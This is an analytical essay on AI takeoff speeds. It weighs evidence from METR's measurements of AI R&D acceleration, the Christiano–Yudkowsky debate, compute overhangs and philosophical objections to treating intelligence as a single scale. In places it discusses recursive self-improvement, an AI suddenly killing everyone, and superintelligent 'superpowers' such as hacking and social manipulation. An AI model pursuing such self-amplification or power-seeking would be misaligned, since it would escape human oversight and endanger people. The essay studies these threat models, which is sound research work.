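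The most thorough measurement of overall progress so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

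The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. These ratios also depend on the scale the index uses.

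METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff were confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had said in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

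Anthropic's faster progress shows that AI now contributes substantially to improving AI, which was only a prediction when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it. It does not show that r is above 1, because the pace of progress could double once with r above or below 1. For example, if AI took over half of the research work and did it instantly, progress would double in speed, but would then stay at that speed until AI could take over something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Estimates of r are meant to determine whether the acceleration will compound.

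## Whether AI should be expected to jump past the human level

AI could also pass people quickly without improving itself. If human researchers raise the intelligence of AI at a steady pace, and all people fall within a short stretch of the scale, AI would go from trailing almost everybody to leading everybody in a short time. Two other arguments for a sudden jump are based on the evolution of humans from apes and on stocks of unused computing power.

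### From "village idiot" to Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from a "village idiot" to Einstein, because people rarely deal with any other kind of mind. Yudkowsky called this view parochial and preferred a scale with room for animals and for minds far above ours, on which the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point.

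His reason was that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes may differ only by a few "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs far more. He added that a chimp could not tell the two men apart, and that our descendants might not see much difference either.

If AI climbs ten points a year and the human range covers two points, AI crosses it in about ten weeks. If the range covers fifty points, the crossing takes five years. The argument for a jump therefore depends on how wide the human range is relative to the pace of AI progress, and brain anatomy is a poor guide to that. Developers improve AI with more computing power, more data and longer training as well as new designs. A chess program plays much better with a thousand times the computing power, even though its design stays the same. Einstein's advantage might likewise take developers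 years to reproduce, even if it came from a few small changes to the brain.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Board games provide the longest records. The research group AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took nearly fifty years to get from beginner level to beating the best human players, and that Go programs took at least thirty. These estimates suggest that the human range is wide.

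Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, use Go to argue the opposite. They point out that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. They also cite DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and, after only three days of training, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

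These figures are compatible because they describe different things. Researchers needed thirty years to take programs through the whole human range, and one year to take them through the professional part of it. Three days is the length of a single training run, which people could start only after decades of research. The three-day figure matters to the speed of a takeoff only if one training run can take an AI from below the human level to far above it in most important kinds of work.

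Language models have crossed the human range more slowly than Yudkowsky expected. In 2025, when a Twitter user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap had been completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed that by distance he meant the time AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He had not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein. In his defence, he said that this stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

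Five years is short compared with the history of AI, but it gives people far more time to respond than a few weeks would. Yudkowsky's concession weakens the argument from the narrow human range but has less effect on his older argument, which relied on an AI that redesigns itself.

Some LessWrong readers suggested that the slow crossing of the human range had more to do with language models than with intelligence. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which quickly brings it to roughly the level of that text. Further progress is harder because little of that text is the work of geniuses. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so a shortage of human examples could not slow it down at the human level. A future AI that depended less on human examples might not slow down there either. Other readers replied that the measured performance of language models had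 kept rising steadily as developers used more computing power. If they are right, progress did not slow down at the human level, and the crossing was slow because the human range is wide.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, and the two brains are still very similar, but humans have vastly more power over the world. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their impact on the environment. If AI follows the same pattern, one more modest improvement could turn a system of limited use into one that transforms the world.

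Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Yudkowsky's debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, adds a comparison of primate brains. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps, and again between chimps and humans. The first increase had fairly dull results, while the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a graph of neuron numbers.

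The best-known reply, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), argues that natural selection did not favour chimps for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made chimps much better at these things, but would have had little effect on how many offspring they left. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful, so they should find the simple changes early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. Alexander compares chimps to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the company opens one, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but few companies would make the mistake of waiting so long.

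Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had not selected humans for skill at nuclear physics either. It had selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains were general enough to build reactors. He concluded that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once, and that developers might find such a change in AI without first building something 95% as general.

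His answer shows that selection for one set of skills can produce others, but not that the weaker versions would go unnoticed. Many intermediate stages separated the common ancestor from modern humans. *Homo erectus*, for example, probably had some language and spread across much of the Old World. Alexander tries scaling the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, which turns the seven million years since the common ancestor into about one year. The comparison is forced, as he says, but it does show how a gradual process can look sudden to people who measure it in years.

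Christiano's reply explains differences among people less well. A reader asked him about the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as anyone else's. Christiano granted that selection had come closer to favouring technological skill in humans than in chimps, so a lack of such selection explains less of the gap between von Neumann and an average person. Commenters on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo's critique of Christiano's reply, also discussed whether simple changes could have made chimps much better at accumulating culture. One thought that they obviously could, since something had turned apes into humans. But many changes could have occurred over seven million years, and the argument for a jump requires that just a few of them account for most of the difference.

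Another explanation is that most human power comes from culture, the knowledge that people build up over generations. A Stone Age newborn raised in a modern family would probably turn out fairly ordinary. Yet Stone Age adults could not do algebra or build engines, because nobody had yet worked out how. In experiments, young children outdo chimps most clearly at copying others and understanding their intentions. A modest improvement in social learning may have allowed knowledge to accumulate.

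If so, the change in the brain was less decisive than the chimp argument suggests, and the gain in power took tens of thousands of years and the work of many people. Language models, by contrast, learn from a large part of everything people have written, so even weak ones have access to knowledge that early humans lacked. An AI that became slightly better at telling good ideas from bad might still get far more out of that knowledge than earlier systems did. This would be an overhang in which the unused resource is knowledge.

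### Unused computing power

Computing power can build up in a similar way. *Why early singularities are softer* sets out Shulman and Sandberg's reasons for expecting a late takeoff to be sharper. Those reasons depend on what is holding AI back.

If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as the richest project can afford, so the takeoff begins at roughly the pace of hardware progress. If software is the limit, spare computing power builds up while researchers search for the missing ideas. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and researchers find those ideas twenty years after the hardware was good enough. A project whose budget would have covered one AI twenty years earlier could then run about a thousand copies from the first day.

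Shulman and Sandberg thought software probably limited progress in AI. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. They suggested that the crucial ideas had to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. They concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

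Their evidence for a software limit also counts against the explosion that is supposed to follow. If extra human researchers hardly speed up the search for ideas, a thousand copies of an AI with human ability should hardly speed it up either. The spare hardware would help more if it made each AI think faster or better, though some experiments would still take as long as before.

AI has also developed differently from their software-limited case. Developers found methods that improve with more computing power and have spent heavily on chips. As a result, little computing power sits unused for lack of an idea. AI now has another kind of overhang, though, because the computing power that trains a leading model can then run the hundreds of thousands of copies that Forethought estimated. This happens with every new model, including those still worse than people at most research, so the effects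 can build up gradually. But if a single model crossed some important threshold, hundreds of thousands of copies of it could be running almost immediately.

### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. They collected examples that seemed likely to be abrupt, some suggested by other people, and found measurements over time for nearly forty trends. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record length for a ship had been growing by one metre a year and a new ship beat it by fifty metres, the jump would count as fifty years of progress.

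They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a material discovered in 1987 that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before. So large jumps happen, and some matter a great deal.

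Ten in about forty is probably too high an estimate of the chance of a jump in AI. Grace and her colleagues looked for jumps, so their sample contains more of them than a random one would. Some of the records were also for things that few customers cared about. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship but lost money as a passenger liner. Many companies are already paying to improve AI capability, and jumps are probably rarer in quantities like that.

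### Christiano, Yudkowsky and smooth trends

Christiano's main argument in *Takeoff speeds* is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which should already be changing the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

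World output now doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, which no large economy sustains today, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. He expected it to last only a few years. According to Alexander, he also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

AI Impacts applied a general form of this test to history. It looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that long ago are very rough. Even the Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this standard, which supports Christiano's view if AI resembles the technologies of the last few thousand years.

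On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* in a live chat, and he and Christiano argued about it over the following days. Yudkowsky's main prediction was that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, rather than speeding up gradually. He thought regulation would keep moderately capable AI out of much of the economy, and that an AI with most of the necessary technology could have very little effect. For example, a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless on ordinary roads.

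He accepted that something less powerful would come before any powerful AI. Before Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but only an hour earlier. He argued that people can usually find some quantity that rose smoothly, but only after they know what happened. In Alexander's example, an AI's IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the trend is the same.

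Christiano answered that large jumps are rare in fields where people already spend a lot of money, because many small improvements add up and investors pay for each of them. He asked Yudkowsky to name technologies, other than nuclear weapons, that had behaved as Yudkowsky expected AI to, and to make a prediction they could check before the end of the world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views on Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five. That put it 11 years ahead of the trend, or about ten after Christiano adjusted for extra hardware and doubtful ratings. He attributed much of the jump to how little effort people had previously put into Go. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the measure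 afterwards to make the history look smooth, but Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Ten years is still a large jump, and Christiano conceded that it was bigger than he had first said.

Most of the time, the two views predicted the same things. Yudkowsky expected ordinary life to continue until a sudden end, so smooth trends before that point were not evidence for or against his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as a success for his view without saying what else it predicted.

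Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could settle. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's figure, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the bet was about how soon AI would become good at mathematics, and fast but smooth progress could have produced the same result.

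Events have supported Christiano on investment and revenue, which grew enormously before any takeoff. His test based on world output remains open, because output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. The 2021 exchange gives reason to trust a smooth trend to predict the quantity it measures, at least for a few years ahead, but much less reason to trust it to predict when that quantity will start to matter.

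### The time-horizon trend up to 2026

The most widely cited trend in AI capability since then is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve for how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time people take, at which the AI succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

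| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date. The trend has since become steeper. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but about every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold a year). Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated the recent rate at tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement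 learning took up a sizable share of computing power.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026, showed no sign of that slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again tenfold a year. METR's update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI did worse on work that calls for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

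So far this is acceleration rather than a jump. A good place to look for a jump is the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which surprised the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March that seemed much too low, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The horizon rose from five hours to twelve in two and a half months. At the old doubling time of 196.5 days, that would have taken about eight months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly six months ahead of the trend. Its horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would represent only about two years of progress at the old rate.

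By the standards of AI Impacts' study, then, nothing remarkable happened, but those standards suit technologies that improve slowly. At METR's old rate, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by nearly 400,000. To be ten years ahead of the trend, the successor to Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of about a thousand working years. AI could go from being an assistant to outperforming whole companies without a discontinuity of that size.

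The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled testers on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too.

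AI looks much less capable when measured on work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates from METR's trend, for horizons at 80% success, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons doubled equally fast on both kinds of work, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted, so the delay may be getting longer.

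Equal steps in the time horizon may also not be equal steps in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether a new model is a big leap or a small increment. The time horizon has a particular problem near the human level, because its units come from the time people need to do a task. Suppose an AI loses track of what it is doing on long projects, and developers fix the fault. If it could then finish projects of any length that people can finish, its time horizon would become infinite, even though it might be no better than a competent person at any of the work.

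## The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity

METR's time horizon can rank AI systems because it measures only the length of the tasks they can complete. Minds differ in many other ways, and critics have long argued that no single scale can measure them all. If they are right, the human level is not a single point that AI can simply rise past.

The one-dimensional model assumes that systems can be ranked in a single order of intelligence, that intelligence can be measured in units, and that a system's level of intelligence is related to how fast it can improve AI. Critics attack different assumptions, and an argument can refute one without affecting the others. A hard takeoff may not require all three.

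### Total and partial orders

A total order is a ranking in which any two things can be compared. Height gives a total order of people, since for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked.

Suppose we count one AI as more capable than another only if it is at least as good at everything we test and better at something. Three systems have these scores:

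| System | Coding | Biology | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 5 |

A ranks above B, or "dominates" it in mathematical terms, because it is better at all three. But C is a better coder than A and worse at the other two, so neither ranks above the other. The same is true of B and C.

We could put the systems in a total order by averaging their scores. With equal weights, A comes first with 7, C second with 5.7 and B last with 5. If coding counts for 80% and the other two abilities for 10% each, C overtakes A by 8.0 to 7.7. No choice of positive weights puts B above A, though. In general, one system beats another under every set of positive weights if and only if it dominates the other. The order of two systems therefore depends on which abilities we think matter most, unless one system dominates the other.

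Dominance is rare among unrelated systems. Suppose two systems are compared on n abilities, and each system is equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the others. The chance that one particular system is ahead on all of them is (½)^n. Either system could be the one ahead, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice that, or 2^(1−n). This is 1 in 2 for two abilities, 1 in 4 for three and 1 in 512 for ten.

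The formula describes systems drawn at random, but developers start from their last model and try to improve it, and many abilities may rise and fall together. If a new system has a 90% chance of beating the old one on each of ten independent abilities, it has about a 35% chance of beating it on all ten. If the chance on each ability is 99%, the chance on all ten is about 90%. So even if minds in general cannot be ranked on a single scale, a particular series of AI systems could be.

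### Goldfish, squirrels and people

Vinge had suggested that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Robin Hanson questioned whether understanding follows a linear ranking, in which no creature can make sense of one much more intelligent than itself.

Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from far more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly abstract from their experience. In his view in 1998, computers had general capabilities but few useful skills. People have both, so he expected them to understand a good deal about minds that surpassed them in many respects. He added that groups of people already understand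 things that none of their members understands alone.

Hanson's argument is about whether people could understand what an advanced AI was doing, not how fast it would improve. Rapid improvement could also undo the advantage he describes. People may be able to understand any idea eventually, but an explanation that takes them ten years to absorb is of little use in a takeoff that lasts ten weeks.

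The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argued that a ladder of intelligence should put eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, in a clear order. Nobody has scientific evidence for such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly compared the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which put humans at the top even though every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors.

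The animals are good evidence that minds cannot all be ranked on one scale, but "smarter than humans" could still mean better than people at every mental task that people do. Kelly therefore also needs to claim that no single AI will ever reach that point. He supports this with the engineer's rule that no design can be best at everything, so a machine that does many jobs will do each less well than a specialised machine.

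That rule gives a reason to expect specialised AI to outperform general AI, but not to expect people to do so, because people are generalists too and face the same trade-offs with a much smaller energy supply. Similarly, a phone takes worse pictures than the best current cameras, but better ones than most cameras of a century ago.

Kelly also lists kinds of mind that might be possible, including one that can imagine a greater mind but not make it, one that can make a greater mind only once, and one that can make a greater mind that makes a still greater one. The last kind would start the intelligence explosion that Good described. By including it, Kelly accepts that one mind can be greater than another in some sense, and that a chain of such minds is conceivable.

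The first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, from 2020, also raised the doubt about ranking. It said that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to assume a total order of intelligent agents. Some LessWrong readers thought this unfair to Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That definition requires superiority in nearly every domain, which is possible without a total order.

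The 2026 version of the entry omits the remark. It cites a different complaint, by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that the usual argument for danger from AI relies on two notions of intelligence, one that includes moral thinking and one that does not. Their complaint is about what an AI would want and has little to do with the speed of a takeoff.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes the most developed philosophical case against a single scale. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and there is no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count.

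Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to measure intelligence as a single quantity by listing the types of mental task, giving each a weight, measuring how well a system does at each, and combining the results in a formula. The system might score 3.56, but somebody else could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different number. They point out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence relies on such a number. A graph of intelligence against time needs a vertical axis that ranks levels of intelligence from lower to higher, and without that ranking, whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

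IQ does not solve the problem. People who do well on the puzzles in IQ tests may also tend to have a wider set of abilities. Language models can score above the human average on the same tests, but their scores do not justify assuming that they have those other abilities too.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it works and behaves like ours, and "strange" to the degree that it does not. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman insight with absurd mistakes. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program completely mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, so these mistakes do not prove that the programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed. People have blind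 spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack intelligence.

This complicates the definition of a takeoff, which starts at human-level AI. Computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997, but AI still struggles with some manual tasks that children find easy. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls systems with such extreme highs and lows "savant systems". She warns that superintelligence may surprise people who expect humanlike AI to come first. AI may never resemble a person overall, so anyone timing a takeoff has to specify the kind of work at which AI reached the human level.

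Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strong against a scale meant to serve every purpose, but a particular purpose can determine how much weight each ability gets. There is no correct overall ranking of vehicles, yet a haulage company can rank lorries by the cost of moving a tonne of goods one kilometre. For a takeoff, the relevant purpose is improving AI, and a useful measure would be how long a system needs to complete a given piece of AI research. That time may be hard to measure, but the purpose gives a reason for choosing it.

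The two philosophers also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. That may be right, but it does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because a system could be better than people on every one of them.

### Bostrom's three senses of intelligence

Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), accuses Bostrom of changing the meaning of "intelligence" in the middle of his argument. He finds three meanings in *Superintelligence*:

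- the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do
- a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, rather like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion begins, like Good's, with the broad ability to do what people do, which includes building AI. To derive rapid growth, he then needs a single quantity to put into his equation.

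Fodor thinks this leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If intelligence is a collection of many abilities, the equation has no single quantity to describe, and an AI might have to improve each ability separately and keep them in balance. If intelligence is a single quantity like IQ, the equation makes sense, but a system with a high score might be useless at building AI. Samantha Atkins made much the same point in 2010, when she denied that a general AI would automatically be an expert in its own code.

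Fodor then rates how plausible several outcomes are under each meaning of intelligence. He considers a quick takeoff likely if intelligence is a single quantity and highly unlikely if it is a collection of abilities. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to acquire a range of "superpowers", from hacking to social manipulation. Fodor considers these highly likely if intelligence covers everything people can do, and highly unlikely under the other two meanings. On his ratings, no single meaning makes both a quick takeoff and the full range of superpowers likely.

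Fodor is right that Bostrom's argument needs a link between the broad definition and the equation. But "highly unlikely" is too strong, because several abilities can improve one another. One reader of his post called the single quantity a red herring because an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

A small example shows that this can be as explosive as growth in one variable. Let x be an AI's skill at writing software and y its skill at designing experiments, and suppose that progress in each depends on both:

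dx/dt = xy and dy/dt = xy

with time in years. If both skills start at 1, they stay equal and both follow the curve 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity after one year. This is the same curve that a single quantity follows when p = 2. The skills do not have to start level. If x starts at 1 and y at 2, both go to infinity after about eight months. Nobody has to combine x and y into an overall score at any point.

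The example assumes that each skill helps improve the other. If y never improved, x would grow only exponentially. Fodor's dilemma therefore has a way out, but anyone who takes it must give reasons to think that the relevant abilities reinforce one another.

### Separate skills and outside tools

Nick Szabo, one of the Extropians, doubted that machine abilities would reinforce one another in this way. Writing before the rise of language models, he argued that people had been transferring human intelligence to machines piece by piece for centuries. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic, and computers later took over logic, accounting and typesetting. Each had its own period of exponential or faster growth. Szabo concluded that the growth belonged to particular operations rather than to intelligence in general. He also expected specialised machines to outcompete any general intelligence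 in the marketplace.

Arithmetic supports this objection, since it suggests that one ability can improve enormously while others barely change. People once regarded mental arithmetic as a main sign of intelligence. Machines now do vastly more arithmetic than all humans combined, but for decades this gave them hardly any ability to write an essay or plan an experiment.

His forecast about the market has been less accurate. Companies now sell general language models that translate, write programs and answer questions about law or medicine, and customers often prefer them to older programs that did only one of these things. Their success means that one round of training can raise many abilities together, which improvements to calculators never did, though it does not prove that all these abilities grow at the same pace.

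Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about the future of AI, distinguishes an individual's mental abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon, for example, takes mines, factories, instruments and the organised work of thousands of people as well as thought. In his view, human thought is one of many contributors to technological progress, and machines that surpass it will not remove the other limits.

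He offers two pieces of historical evidence. Tools and culture have greatly increased human power in the last 20,000 years, although brains have not grown and may even have shrunk. Computers have also been superhuman at calculation and memory for decades, yet the world economy's growth slowed from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

The history of tools and culture is better evidence than the economic slowdown, because it shows how much can change while individual minds stay the same, though not how much would change if those minds also improved. The slowdown is weak evidence, as Vinding acknowledges. Until recently, computers took over only some mental work and people did the rest, so growth could stay slow even if automating all mental work would greatly accelerate it.

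Vinding's point also applies less to AI research than to the whole economy. An AI that designs better software needs chips, electricity and data, but not a new mine or factory for each improvement. If software alone could take AI far enough, capability could rise quickly while the physical economy hardly changed. More's two separate doubts left this possibility open in 1998.

### Superhuman ability without a scale

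Some people who expect superintelligence readily agree that intelligence has many dimensions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no on a page titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book about the dangers of AI. They also accept that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power.

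They deny that any of this would stop AI near the human level. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, they write, yet humans are far more capable than chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and people, even if AI had limitations of its own.

The comparison with chimpanzees answers Kelly's objection, because it shows that one kind of mind can be far more powerful than another without any agreed scale. But it does not settle how quickly AI could open a similar gap, because the gap between humans and chimpanzees took millions of years to develop. A forecast that AI will do so in weeks requires an explanation of what grows and what makes it grow faster.

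*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, treats the single scale as a harmless simplification. It borrows from a parody paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which purports to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. The parody argues that largeness might mean height, weight or volume, and that people vary in all three, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. The same reasoning would apply to a cargo ship, which is larger than any person on all three.

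The post then proposes to define AGI as AI that nobody can find any way in which it is less capable than people. The arrival of AGI may be hard to date by this definition, just as a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp at some point even though it is hard to name the day.

The joke is a good reply to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It does not answer Fodor's dilemma, because a machine's size does not determine how fast it can make other machines larger. If someone predicted runaway growth in size, it would matter a great deal whether height, weight or volume was responsible.

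AGI Friday's definition is also a poor guide to when a takeoff might begin, because AI meets it only when its weakest skill is good enough. An AI could be far better than people at AI research for years and still not meet the definition because it was bad at folding laundry.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped to develop the post's argument, disagreed with part of it in a comment. He expected even very capable AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and harm the systems themselves. They might learn to avoid their weak points, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but he thought a system attempting something big would sooner or later run into tasks it was very bad at. Easwaran did not think this removed the danger from AI, but he expected events to look weirder than in the usual stories, where AI solves every problem smoothly.

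### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers had already tried to reformulate the argument to avoid this objection. In "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a section of his 2010 paper, he replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. H is any capacity we care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science.

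The argument is then the same as the one for intelligence, except that the proportionality thesis applies only to G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G keeps rising from one generation to the next. Chalmers also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, so H rises too.

If the level of H that interests us requires a thousandfold rise in G, then 73 generations of 10% growth are enough, and the process does not have to continue forever. The link between G and H also needs to hold only for one type of system that developers know how to build, not for all possible minds.

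Chalmers adds that the self-improving AI may not need H if it can build something else that has it. In his example, skill at design is unlikely to make a system happy, but it might enable the system to create happy ones. Similarly, an AI that knew little biology might be able to train another AI to be an excellent biologist, if it had the necessary data.

Programming ability might also explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems improves much less. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He suspects that enough capacities would rise with G, the self-amplifying capacity, to make the explosion interesting, but he considers the extent of the correlation an open question.

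His version doesn't require ranking squirrels, people and machines. It still requires units, because "10% more G" has no meaning without them, and it still makes the next improvement depend on the present level of G. It is therefore still a one-dimensional model, but of programming ability instead of intelligence. Programming ability may itself be a collection of different skills, in which case Fodor's question applies to G too.

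### Which assumptions the objections defeat

The objections do different amounts of damage to the three assumptions in the one-dimensional model.

| Objection | A single ranking of all minds | Units of intelligence | A system's level determines how fast it improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
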